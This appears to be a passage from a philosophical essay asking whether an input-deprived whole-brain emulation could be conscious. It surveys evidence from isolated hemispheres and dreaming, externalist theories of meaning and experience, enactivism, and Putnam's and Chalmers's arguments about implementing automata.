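Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, has given different results. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Blood flow in their isolated hemispheres was low, but activity in regions that normally work together still rose and fell in sync.

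For the older boy, the team also used a program trained on scans of adults with severe brain damage. Some of the adults were minimally conscious, showing complex responses to the world, and the others had only reflexes. The program gave the isolated hemisphere a 0.65 probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group, compared with 0.96 for the connected one. The absolute numbers mean little because the program had no category for a healthy brain, and the connected hemisphere belonged to a boy who attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. At most, the result suggests that the isolated hemisphere was less conscious than the connected one.

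*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, June 2026) reports scans of 26 people who had had the operation. The researchers looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that is more active when people remember, plan or daydream. Only eight isolated hemispheres had enough undamaged tissue for the test, and as a group these still showed the network. In two patients who also had scans from before the operation, the original network had split into two. The isolated hemispheres had partly lost the usual opposition between this network and other regions, in which one becomes less active as the other becomes more so. The researchers take this as a sign that any consciousness there may be reduced.

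Bauer and colleagues consider the default-mode network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can survive in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma, so its presence doesn't show that anyone is daydreaming. They add that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it during vivid experiences, so it may not even be necessary. The scans and the EEGs are therefore compatible, because a hemisphere could keep its networks and still be in a state like deep sleep.

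### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) might give a clearer answer, because it doesn't depend on the person's senses or behaviour. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull to activate a patch of cortex and use EEG to record how the activity spreads. They convert the response into a grid of ones and zeros that shows which areas responded at each moment, and calculate how far a computer can compress it. The grid compresses easily if only one spot responds or the same wave spreads across the whole cortex. The index is high when many regions affect one another in different ways, because the grid is then much harder to compress.

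PCI has detected disconnected consciousness in dreamers and people under ketamine, whose scores stay close to waking levels. It can also identify conscious patients who respond little or not at all after a brain injury. Neither Colombo's team nor Bauer's used it on the isolated hemispheres, but both name it as a next step. One obstacle is that stimulating tissue prone to epilepsy is risky. Bayne and colleagues suggest instead measuring the complexity of the EEG without stimulating the brain, which is safer but doesn't directly test how brain regions affect one another.

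Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, question whether such measures could establish that an island is conscious. Researchers validated the measures by comparing them with ordinary signs of consciousness in people and animals, and an island gives no such signs. A high score might therefore show only that the cortex is complex. Bayne and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the makers of the first thermometers had a similar problem and that scientists can extend a measure step by step from clear cases to harder ones. An isolated human hemisphere is a fairly small step from a sleeping brain, an organoid is a larger one, and an emulation, which may have no physical activity resembling an EEG, is larger still.

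Brain measures of consciousness can also fail in easier cases. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* reports that some failed to detect consciousness in people who could squeeze a hand on command, including people who were paralysed but had received no anaesthetic.

### What carries over to an emulation

How well a human case predicts Hanna's input-deprived day depends on which parts of her brain's normal situation it preserves.

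| Case | Input from the senses | Arousal signals from the brainstem | Earlier contact with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Mostly blocked | Yes | Yes |
| Dreaming | Mostly blocked | Yes, in a different pattern from waking | Yes |
| Isolated hemisphere | None, except sometimes smell | None | Yes, though often through damaged tissue |
| Organoid | None | None | None |
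| Input-deprived emulation of Hanna | None | Yes, from the simulated brainstem | Yes, before the scan |

A Guillain–Barré patient is a closer match for Hanna's emulation than the isolated hemisphere, even though the hemisphere is the most completely cut off. The isolated hemisphere lacks arousal signals from the brainstem and thalamus, but a whole-brain emulation includes both structures, so the simulated cortex would still receive those signals. Her day also starts from the state of a brain that has just woken up. If the emulation can have experiences at all, they would most likely be something like the patient's hallucinations and dreams.

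Engineers could lose this advantage by leaving out parts of the brain. The Fugaku mouse simulation, which had only a cortex and no neuromodulators, resembled an isolated hemisphere more than a dreaming brain. Whether artificial stimulation could repair such a model depends on what arousal signals do. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The signals may only switch the cortex into the right state, in which case another source could do the same. Alternatively, the activity below the cortex may itself be part of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case no amount of stimulation could replace it.

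Hanna's emulation would also start with a brain shaped by decades of seeing, hearing and moving. Dreamers and people who go blind later in life have a similar history, and some philosophers argue that even dreams depend on it. The human evidence is therefore a much better guide to a scanned brain than to a brain model that engineers designed from scratch and never connected to anything. Such a model would be closer to an organoid.

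There is less evidence about how long a brain can stay conscious without outside input. A dream may last minutes, and a ketamine dream perhaps as long as the operation. The Guillain–Barré patients who remember being conscious often can't say for how much of the time. Bayne and colleagues accept that a brain might sustain experience alone for a short period but need outside input to continue for longer. Seventeen hours without any input is longer than most of the well-documented cases, and nobody has shown that a brain would remain conscious for months or years.

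## Does experience depend on a body and an outside world?

Dreamers, patients on ketamine and people paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome all have living bodies and years of past contact with the world, so their cases can't show whether a mind could do without either. Some philosophers think it couldn't. They hold a form of externalism, the view that a mind depends on more than what goes on inside the head. Some externalists apply this only to what words and thoughts are about, while others apply it to experience too. They also disagree about whether a mind must be connected to the world now or whether a past connection is enough. This matters for Hanna's emulation because a scan copies the effects of her past, and disconnecting the emulation afterwards wouldn't remove them.

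### A brain in a vat and its word "tree"

Hilary Putnam points out at the start of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a word or picture doesn't refer to something merely by resembling it. The printed name "Winston Churchill" looks nothing like Churchill but refers to him, and a shape that happened to look like him might refer to nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* gives another of Putnam's examples, in which a Martian on a planet without trees sees a blob of paint and forms a mental image exactly like a human's image of a tree. The Martian's image isn't of a tree, because no tree helped cause it.

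Putnam then imagines a brain that has always been in a vat, where a computer feeds it the signals a body would send. The arrangement came about by chance, so nobody who knew about trees designed the signals. When this brain thinks "there is a tree", its word "tree" has no connection with trees. If the word refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer regularly causes the brain's tree images. The same goes for its words "brain" and "vat", so Putnam concludes that if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false.

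Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, replies that more general words escape this argument. A being in a vat could correctly think "my inputs come from a computer simulation", because the meaning of these words doesn't depend on which objects the thinker has met. For an isolated emulation, though, the more important point is that Putnam asks only what the vat brain's thoughts are about, and doesn't deny that it has experiences.

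Hanna's emulation differs from Putnam's brain because real trees helped shape the brain the engineers scanned. Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which a person joins a simulation after an ordinary life and seems to fly to Las Vegas. The person's belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false, because "Las Vegas" still refers to the city outside. Their older beliefs, such as those about where they were born, are still true. So on the first day of a sealed run, Hanna would be wrong to think there was a tree at the bus stop, but right about the oak outside her old school.

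According to Chalmers, a person's idea of reality is anchored to the world where they have lived most of their life. If the sealed run lasted for decades, "tree" would presumably come to refer to the simulated trees. Her words needn't all change at once. If a simulated passenger introduced a simulated dog called Rex, "Rex" would refer to that dog from the start. In an input-deprived run, her words would have nothing new to refer to, so "tree" would go on referring to real trees, as it does when someone dreams.

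### Whether the simulated town is a real place

Chalmers argues that people who had spent their whole lives in a simulation would be right about most things. If physicists found that electrons and quarks consist of a more basic level of bits that follows an algorithm, we would conclude that tables exist and are made of bits. We would also still believe in tables if we learned that someone outside space and time had created the world, or that our minds lie outside physical space, as Descartes believed. Chalmers thinks that living in a lifelong simulation amounts to all three being true, so the inhabitants' tables would be real and made of bits.

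One objection is that a simulated tree is only a simulation. Chalmers answers that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie the physics of a real world. He adds that if a computation can do that, it doesn't matter what carries it out or whether somebody built it as a simulation.

Hanna's town would probably be less complete than this. If the engineers simulated only the town, her beliefs about what lay beyond the ring road would be false. If they simulated buses and trees but no atoms, she would be wrong about chemistry. Chalmers accepts that simpler simulations would lead to such errors, and argues only that many ordinary beliefs about nearby things could still be true.

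The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat has systematically false beliefs, because we are directly acquainted with spatial properties that nothing in the computer has. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies by comparing space with colour. Apples seem to have a simple, primitive redness that isn't among their physical properties, but they are still red because some other property plays the role of redness. Patterns of bits could play the role of space in the same way. Hanley (2016) finds Chalmers's view attractive in other respects but argues, based on the meaning of words for kinds of things, that it doesn't defeat scepticism.

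Horgan assumes that the vat brain's experiences are just like ours, so this dispute is about whether its beliefs are true and bears on consciousness only indirectly. If someone says that Hanna can't be conscious in a sealed run because there is no world for her to be in contact with, Chalmers can reply that the simulated town is real. But this reply can't prove that she is conscious, because he requires the simulated objects to be connected in the right way to somebody's experiences. He says that a computation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation. It would be circular to infer Hanna's experiences from the reality of the town and the reality of the town from her experiences.

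### Experience as representation

In *Experience as Representation*, the philosopher Fred Dretske extends externalism to experience. He holds that what an experience is like consists entirely in the properties it represents things as having. When someone sees an orange pumpkin, their brain represents something as orange, but nothing in the brain is orange or pumpkin-shaped, just as a book can describe a dragon without containing one.

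On Dretske's account, an experience can represent something that isn't there. He compares hallucinating a pink rat to a fault in a radar set that shows an approaching aircraft when the sky is empty. The blip still represents an approaching aircraft because an approaching aircraft produces that kind of blip when the radar is working. An emulation without input could therefore have an experience of a bus, even with no bus in the street or inside the computer.

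Dretske thinks that, on any plausible theory, brain states get this power of representation from the relations that a system "bears (or bore)" to things outside it. The words in brackets allow for relations that have ended. But the theory also implies that two physically identical beings with different histories could have different experiences.

William Lycan defends this result in *The Representational Theory of Qualia*. He argues that if experiences are representations, whatever determines what they represent also determines what they are like, and for colours that includes physical properties in the person's surroundings. He adds that if two identical people lived in surroundings so different that everything their minds represented differed, nobody could ever have reason to think their experiences were the same.

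Ned Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment challenges the view that experience is just representation. On Inverted Earth, the sky is yellow and people call it "blue". A traveller arrives wearing lenses that swap the colours back, and notices nothing odd. After many years, the traveller's visual states come to represent the local colours, so the state produced by looking at the sky now represents yellow. Block thinks the experience has stayed the same, and concludes that experience can't just be representation. Lycan replies that Block has given no reason to rule out that the experience changed too.

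Much the same could happen to Hanna over a long sealed run, as her representations of real colours gradually became representations of simulated ones. If Lycan is right, her experiences might change too, but she would never notice, because nothing in her brain model would reflect the difference. Chalmers finds this kind of unnoticed change implausible in his dancing qualia argument. Lycan thinks he can answer this objection, and is more troubled by the objection that similarities between experiences don't match similarities in what they represent.

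In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Adam Pautz argues that the evidence favours the view that experience depends only on what is inside the head. *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* describes one of his arguments, in which two people have different experiences even though their experiences have the same causal connections with the things they represent. For example, a chemical might taste bitter to one person and mild to the other because their brains process it differently. If causal connections with the world determined what experiences were like, the chemical should taste the same to both. Externalists, who reject this view, can avoid that result, but only by appealing to something besides those connections or giving up another of their assumptions. The brain's processing seems the more natural explanation.

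### Swampman and the scanner

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a perfect physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson argued that Swampman couldn't really recognise them, because it had never met them, and that its words had no meaning.

Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* distinguishes two histories that Swampman lacks: the personal history of learning that concerned Davidson, and the evolutionary history that concerns her more. She and Dretske are among the philosophers who explain what mental states represent by what those states, or the organs that produce them, are for. On their view, Swampman's eyes aren't for seeing, because no ancestor of his survived by using eyes like them.

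*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the opposing intuition that a being physically just like a normal human has thoughts about things, however it came to exist. Lycan rejects a similar objection, that Swampman would surely have experiences.

Unlike Swampman, a scanned emulation has Hanna's memory of her bus route because Hanna drove that route. If she had driven a different one, the scan would have produced a different memory. A strict externalist could object that the computer never learned anything. But children's eyes are for seeing because children inherit a copied plan, and they have no evolutionary history of their own beyond that inheritance. Anyone who explains mental content by evolution already accepts that copying can pass it on, and so has little reason to deny that a scan can do so too.

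The true counterpart of Swampman is an emulation made without scanning a brain. Suppose a faulty machine fills a computer's memory with random digits, and by chance they encode the same brain, body and town as in Hanna's sealed run. The two computers then go through exactly the same states all day, so any difference between them must come from how their initial states came about.

This difference affects which of a mind's beliefs are true. Chalmers considers a mind created recently, with all its memories, in an equally new simulation. Such a mind has mostly false beliefs about the past and mostly true ones about the present, while the reverse holds for someone who entered a simulation yesterday. The random Hanna correctly believes that her simulated bus is late but wrongly believes that she went to school.

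It is more controversial whether the random Hanna has experiences. Dretske holds that the representations involved in belief come from an individual's learning, while those involved in sensory experience come from evolution. Hanna starts learning about her town at six o'clock, but she could never acquire an evolutionary past, so on this version of the theory she seems to have no experiences at all. That is hard to accept, because two brain models could react identically to every bump in the road even though only one of them included someone who felt it. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, observe that almost all philosophers would call history irrelevant to whether a structure is conscious at all, even if some think it affects which perceptual state the structure is in. They don't dispute this, although they think consciousness requires a good deal else from the world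 outside the brain.

### Moving in order to see

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed a sensorimotor theory of vision. On their account, seeing is exploring the world using practical knowledge of how sensory signals change with movement. When Hanna turns her head, the image of the street slides across her eyes in a predictable way, and when she drives towards a parked van, its image grows.

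A sealed emulation can do this, because what it sees of the simulated town changes whenever its simulated body moves. Only the relation between movement and sensation matters here, and that relation is the same whether the street is real or simulated.

Without any input, Hanna still has the practical knowledge but can't use it, because nothing changes when she tries to move her eyes. If vision requires actual exploration, she can't see. Yet dreamers have visual experiences while their eyes take in almost nothing. A sensorimotor theorist can reply that dreams draw on patterns learned while awake, but if so, a past connection with the world is enough for at least some kinds of experience.

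### The vat that turns into a body

Cosmelli and Thompson defend the enactive approach, which treats consciousness as something a whole living creature does in its surroundings. They ask what it would take to keep a brain working in a vat.

1. The brain's needs change from moment to moment with its own activity. Busy regions need more blood, and the brain helps to control its glucose supply through hormones released outside it.
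2. The vat must therefore respond to the brain continuously, and the brain must partly control the vat.
3. To imitate sight, the vat must stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's own commands to move the eyes.
4. These devices mustn't upset the life support, so the brain has to regulate them too.
5. A vat that did all this would be a substitute body, and together with the brain it would make an agent in a world.

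Cosmelli and Thompson propose that consciousness belongs to this entire system, which must regulate the flow of matter and energy through itself and control its own interactions with the outside world. A year later, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argued that the minimum biological requirements for consciousness include a living body.

On a strict reading, the first requirement counts against Hanna's emulation even with the cable in place, as Seth's argument from metabolism does. On a looser reading, a simulated metabolism and a simulated street would be enough, so a sealed emulation could qualify. "The outside world" would then have to mean the world outside the agent, even if that world was inside the computer.

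There is some support for the looser reading. Kanai and Ma allow that the organisation an emulation must reproduce may include a body and surroundings. Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017), in *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, count virtual agents in a simulated reality as one of four possible kinds of conscious system, though they don't argue that such agents would be conscious. Cosmelli and Thompson themselves cite, as evidence that the body matters, an experiment in which infant ferrets heard through virtual copies of adult ears. Changes in how the growing brain represents the direction of sounds seem to come entirely from changes in the ears and other structures outside the nervous system. But a computed substitute for part of the body was evidently good enough for the auditory cortex.

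Critics usually reply that enactivists confuse causes of consciousness with parts of it, an objection Cosmelli and Thompson attribute to Block. A brain needs blood, but it doesn't follow that the heart is part of anyone's experience. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that nobody has a clear way to separate the two. In a living animal, any change in the neurons brings changes in blood flow and chemistry, so nobody can keep the brain's activity the same while taking away the body.

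Hanna's brain model is software that computes each new state from its previous state and the signals that reach it. Engineers could record all those signals during a sealed run, delete the body and the town, and then feed the recording to a fresh copy of the brain model with the same random digits. The copy would go through exactly the same states as the original. An enactivist can still say that something is missing, because a different command to the muscles would no longer change the signals that came back. But the enactivist would then be claiming that the interaction matters in itself, whether or not the brain needs it to work, and the physiology of blood and glucose doesn't establish that.

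Cosmelli and Thompson's evidence also supports the need for a body more strongly than the need for surroundings. They cite an estimate that the brain spends no more than 1% of its energy on demands from the environment, and they stress that it generates most of its activity itself. Dreams are consistent with this, since a sleeper's brain has lost most of its contact with the room but still regulates a heartbeat. An emulation without input has no body to regulate either, unless the engineers keep a simulated heart and gut.

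Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that a mind like ours depends so closely on the details of the body's internal physiology that the usual distinction between a program and the machinery running it breaks down. Engineers could respond by simulating those details too, which would take more computation. Anyone who thinks only real physiology will do has to explain why, and pointing to the body may not help. Robert Rupert argues in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* that attention to bodily processes makes no progress on the hard problem, the question of why any physical process, in the body or the brain, comes with experience.

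### Guessing at causes that aren't there

Predictive processing, the theory from which Seth starts, might also seem to require a world. If perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its signals, there ought to be causes to guess about. In a sealed run there are, because a simulated kettle causes the simulated sound of boiling. The input-deprived run is less simple, and a rule for updating guesses shows why:

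new guess = old guess + k × (signal − old guess)

Here k is the weight the brain gives to sensory input. Suppose Hanna's brain model predicts a brightness of 80, but the signal from her silent optic nerve is 0. If k is 0.5, the guess falls to 40, then 20, then 10, and she soon perceives darkness. If k is 0, as it nearly is in sleep, the missing input has no effect, and her brain model's own activity can produce a sunny street. Real brains are far more complicated, but the theory allows both outcomes, and both are experiences. Because the guess is made inside the brain, it can occur without an outside world, which only affects whether the guess is correct.

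### Verdicts on four emulations

The verdicts below assume that a computer could have experiences if it met a theory's other conditions. The column on meaning shows what "tree" refers to, and the other columns show whether there would be experience. The random emulation is the one that duplicates Hanna's sealed run by chance.

| Emulation | Meaning (Putnam, Chalmers) | Representation (Dretske) | Sensorimotor (O'Regan and Noë) | Enactive (Cosmelli and Thompson) | Predictive processing |
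|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a robot | Real trees, which she has met | Yes: her states have the right history | Yes: moving changes what she senses | Only if simulated metabolism counts as life | Yes: she guesses at real causes |
| Sealed | Real trees at first, simulated ones after many years | Yes: the scan passes on her history | Yes: moving a simulated body has the same effect | Only if a simulated body and world count too | Yes: she guesses at simulated causes |
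| Input-deprived | Real trees, through memory | Yes: an experience needs no object present | No seeing, but perhaps dreams based on past skill | No: she has no body to regulate and no world to act in | Yes: darkness or something like a dream |
| Sealed, random | Simulated trees, once she has met some | No: she has no evolutionary history | Yes, if having the skill is enough without having learned it | Same as sealed: history isn't required | Yes: her model fits the town by luck |

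## Is a computation with no input rich enough to be a mind?

Isolation can trouble a functionalist who accepts that a simulated body and town are good enough for Hanna. Many functionalists hold that an emulation has a mind because the physical machine implements, or really carries out, the right computation. Taken as a whole, a sealed or input-deprived emulation is an automaton without input. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every automaton of that kind, which would mean that a rock implements Hanna's whole day.

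Input matters because it gives a machine more than one possible future. At a pedestrian crossing with a button, a green light can stay green or turn amber depending on whether someone presses the button. Over five ticks of the clock, there are 32 possible sequences of pressing or not pressing it. A light on a timer has only one possible future from each state, and because it has a limited number of states, it must eventually return to one of them and repeat itself. The same is true of any finite automaton without input, however large.

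### Putnam's proof

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) note in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Putnam did more than any other philosopher to establish this kind of functionalism in the 1960s and 1970s. The theorem, published in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), was part of his case for abandoning it.

Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks around it keeps altering it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton with two states, A and B, that always goes from A to B and from B to A. The proof runs as follows:

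1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 be the set of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. These sets don't overlap, because the rock never repeats a state.
2. Say that the rock is in physical state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in physical state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
3. Pair a with A and b with B.
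4. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence ABABABA.
5. The laws of physics and the rock's surroundings make each state lead to the next, so the rock implements the automaton.

The same method works for longer sequences. If Hanna's emulation takes ten steps per millisecond, her seventeen-hour day has 612 million steps. We can divide seventeen hours of the rock's existence into 612 million intervals and group together those in which the emulation would be in the same state. The rock then matches her whole day.

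Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that a and b are arbitrary collections of states that nobody would otherwise group together, because nobody has an objective test that separates natural groupings from unnatural ones, and whether something has a mind ought to be an objective matter. The definitions of a and b also don't change with time. The clock is used only to pick out sets of physical states, and those sets would be the same at any hour.

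### What the rock would have done

According to Chalmers, the real problem is that Putnam's rock has the right history but not the right counterfactuals, which are facts about what it would have done if its state or surroundings had been different. To implement a rule that takes state A to state B, a system must enter the physical state corresponding to B whenever it is in the one corresponding to A, however it got there.

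The rock fails this test even for the steps it actually takes. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler and might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that a being who knew everything about the rock at one moment could work out what came next. But this being would also need to know what the surroundings will do during the next minute, and granting it that knowledge comes close to assuming the result.

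The rock also fails to implement the automaton's rules for states that this run never reaches. Suppose the automaton has further states C, D and E, with rules that lead from C to D and from D to E, and the run reaches none of them. Nothing in the rock corresponds to C, so there is no fact about what the rock would do in C. Putnam matched the rock only to a trace, the list of states from a single run.

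Putnam objected that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that the counterfactuals at issue don't, because they work like laws of nature. The law of gravity applies to any two masses in any circumstances, and a regularity that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today wouldn't be a law.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's proof by requiring the object to have a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of new states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it in.

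Suppose somebody straps a watch to the rock and fits a knob with two positions. The automaton is a traffic light on a timer, with a fourth state, flashing, that leads to red. The table shows which state of the light each combination of tick and knob stands for:

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knob at 1 | Green | Amber | Red | Green |
| Knob at 2 | Flashing | Red | Green | Amber |

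Every combination of watch reading and dial position leads to the right next state. A passing cloud makes no difference, because the watch keeps going. The light may never flash on the actual run, with the dial at 1, but if the dial had been at 2 at the first tick, the rock would have gone from flashing to red, as the rules require. With enough dial positions and a clock that never runs out of new states, the same method implements any automaton that takes no input. Most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and something that can serve as a dial, such as the marks on a rock.

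Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, not that rocks have minds. A clock and a dial have all the structure such an automaton requires. He writes that "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way." A wind-up toy, or a videotape of his life, could go through a fixed sequence of states without thinking.

### Hanna's day and an idle disk

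This conclusion is awkward for isolated emulations. If Hanna's computer has N bits of memory, it has 2^N possible states. A disk of N bits that nobody writes to works as a dial with 2^N positions. Together, this disk and a watch that never stops implement the same inputless automaton as the computer running Hanna's day. That automaton also includes every other day she might have had from a different starting state.

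Hardly anyone would say that the disk and the watch are driving a bus and thinking about lunch. Implementing that automaton therefore can't be a functionalist's reason for calling the emulation conscious.

The problem doesn't arise when the cable is connected, because the computer would respond differently to a red light and a green one, while the disk and watch would do the same thing either way. Unplugging the cable seems to turn a system with a rich structure into one with almost none, although every processor works as before. This suggests that the fault lies in how the emulation is described, not in the emulation itself. The universe as a whole presumably has no input either, and it contains minds. A system with no outside input can have parts that receive a great deal of input from one another, and describing the whole system as a single sequence of states leaves those parts out.

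### Moving the boundary inward

Chalmers's example of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, but whose brains would still respond to stimulation, suggests one answer. Such people still have an input, which is stimulation of the optic nerve, or of the visual cortex if the nerve is damaged too, but it is stuck at a blank value. The boundary of the system moves inward, past the damaged parts, for both input and output.

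If we draw the boundary of the computation around the brain model, a sealed emulation has an input. So does an input-deprived emulation, as long as its program still contains the rules for signals on the optic nerve.

Whether the rules are still there depends on the engineers. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, often delete code that can never run. If the engineers declare that the optic nerve will carry no signals all day, the compiler may remove the code that handles them. Hanna's day then unfolds exactly as it would have otherwise, but the optic nerve can no longer affect it. Chalmers's boundary would have to move further in, to a part of the visual system that can still respond.

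Moving the boundary gives the automaton an input, but Chalmers admits that this isn't enough if each of its states is still a single label with no internal structure. A clock and a dial are no longer enough to implement every automaton, because they do the same thing whatever the input. But an object that also has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder does, implements every automaton that shares its outward behaviour. For example, one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another calculates at length whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. With a dial and an input memory attached, the first machine counts as implementing the second. Functionalism then almost becomes behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists only in being disposed to behave in certain ways.

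Scheutz argues in *Do Walls Compute After All?* that a wall can also implement automata that take input. The wall's surface counts as where input arrives, and its interior as where the automaton's states are. Like the interior, the surface never repeats a state, so one can pair its states with whatever input symbols the automaton needs. Scheutz concludes that nobody has yet found an adequate definition of implementation, and doesn't infer that walls think.

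A natural defence is to restrict what counts as input. A word processor has to respond to key presses, and warmth on a wall isn't a key press. This helps with the connected emulation, which receives light through cameras. It helps much less when the boundary where input arrives is inside the computer, because a signal on the simulated optic nerve is a number in memory and could take almost any physical form.

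### States with many parts

Chalmers's other answer doesn't need any input. It replaces simple automata with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of parts:

[S1, S2, …, Sn]

Each part of the computation has a few possible values, and a rule determines its next value from the current values of the other parts, or often just its neighbours. A Turing machine has one part for each square of the tape and one for the head. In a brain model, the parts might be voltages and synapse strengths.

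Any finite combinatorial automaton has an equivalent simple automaton with a separate label for each possible list of values. The two go through the same steps, but the combinatorial version is much harder to implement. To implement it, a physical system needs a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect one another according to the rules for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. The idle disk has many separate regions, but none affects any other.

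An emulation of Hanna's brain has this structure with or without the cable. If one neuron had stayed silent, another would have fired later, and a third not at all. In effect, the boundary has moved inward to each neuron, whose input comes from the rest of the brain. The same is true of a paralysed person with no working senses, and Chalmers thinks this could be why such a person has a mind.

Some false implementations still qualify. An object could have three regions, each of which copies the full contents of all three at every step. Every region would then hold a complete record of the past, and a theorist could pair each record with whatever value the automaton requires. But the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long. With one region for each of Hanna's 86 billion neurons, they would be about 3 × 10^87 times as long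 after eight steps, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At ten steps per millisecond, the object would be too large for the universe in less than a millisecond.

No such object could exist, but Chalmers is still troubled that the definition would count it. One remedy would be to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but Chalmers doesn't work this out.

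The requirement of separate regions causes a different problem, because ordinary computers move data around. With virtual memory, the number that represents one neuron's voltage may move from place to place, while a pointer records its current location. But dropping the requirement would make combinatorial automata as easy to implement as simple ones. Chalmers suggests that a computer that moves data this way implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers, and that the relation between that automaton and the emulation is purely mathematical. An emulation on a stored-program computer would need an account like this.

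### Doubts about combinatorial states

*Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* (Brown, 2012) suggests that finite combinatorial automata without input have trivial implementations very similar to the ones they were meant to exclude. If so, Chalmers's second answer fails when there is no input, which is the case for an isolated emulation. The explosion in size gives some protection, but only to large automata. Copying everything in a two-part automaton only doubles the records at each step, so ten steps need about a thousand times the space, which a real object might have. Hanna's brain model is safe from this trick, but there may be others that work on it.

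Brown also finds the formalism too powerful. A part's next value can depend on the whole list in any way, so such an automaton can finish any computation in a single step. Without further limits, it can even "compute" functions that no Turing machine can. A brain model doesn't use this freedom, since each neuron responds by a simple rule to the cells connected to it. A functionalist could therefore require the rules to be local.

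Miłkowski (2011) thinks the account is too narrow because it lists only abstract states. It leaves out facts about how computations happen in the physical world, such as their timing, which researchers need to study behaviour. An emulation that took a thousand years to simulate one second would be the same combinatorial automaton as one that ran in real time. Most functionalists would accept this, since nothing inside the slow emulation would differ.

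The philosopher Shagrir argues that even good definitions of implementation allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once, and that such a system would have several minds if computation is enough for a mind. In the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss made the related point that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person under a suitable grouping of its states. Chalmers accepts a modest version, in which a computer running two complex AI programs would have two minds. If so, Hanna's computer might contain other minds besides hers, but hers would still exist.

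### Four states or one

Kanai and Ma's small system of two registers, with input u and output x, shows what isolation removes and what it leaves. In symbols, its rules are:

x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. The system has four states:

| State (x, y) | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 1 | Output if u stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
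| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 … |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 … |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 … |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … |

When the input can vary, the system can get from any state to any other. Setting u to 1 four times in a row takes it through all four states. If u stays at 0, the system only swaps x and y, so the states 0, 0 and 1, 1 never change and the other two alternate for ever. The system then can't move between these three groups of states.

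Kanai and Ma define a system's boundary canonical structure by treating two states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs under every possible future sequence of inputs. With u fixed at 0, this definition still separates all four states, because their output sequences in the table differ. If the system also has no output, no state leads to any outward difference, so all four merge into one.

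Under a definition based on outward behaviour, losing the output is a bigger problem than losing the input. If the muscle commands in Hanna's brain model are disconnected, a daydream about the sea, a nightmare and a blank all count as the same state. Kanai and Ma already think this definition is too weak for consciousness, because their table of stored answers satisfies it.

Their alternative, the mechanism-enriched structure, also includes the system's internal parts. Two states are the same only if every part would give the same readings after every admissible change to any part. Reading x and y is enough to tell the four states apart, whether or not a wire carries x to the outside. Changing a part shows how it affects the others. Setting y to 1 in the state 0, 0 makes the system leave its fixed point and begin to alternate, so a change to an inner part can reconnect the pieces of the map.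 Nobody has to make these changes, because the definition concerns what would happen if somebody did. The perturbational complexity index relies on a similar idea.

A rock with a watch and a three-position dial can implement the swapping system as a simple automaton. Dial position 1 stands for (0, 1) on odd ticks and (1, 0) on even ticks, position 2 stands for (0, 0), and position 3 stands for (1, 1). But turning the dial from 2 to 1 changes y on an odd tick, giving (0, 1), and x on an even tick, giving (1, 0). The rock lacks the system's mechanism-enriched structure because no part of it plays the role of y throughout.

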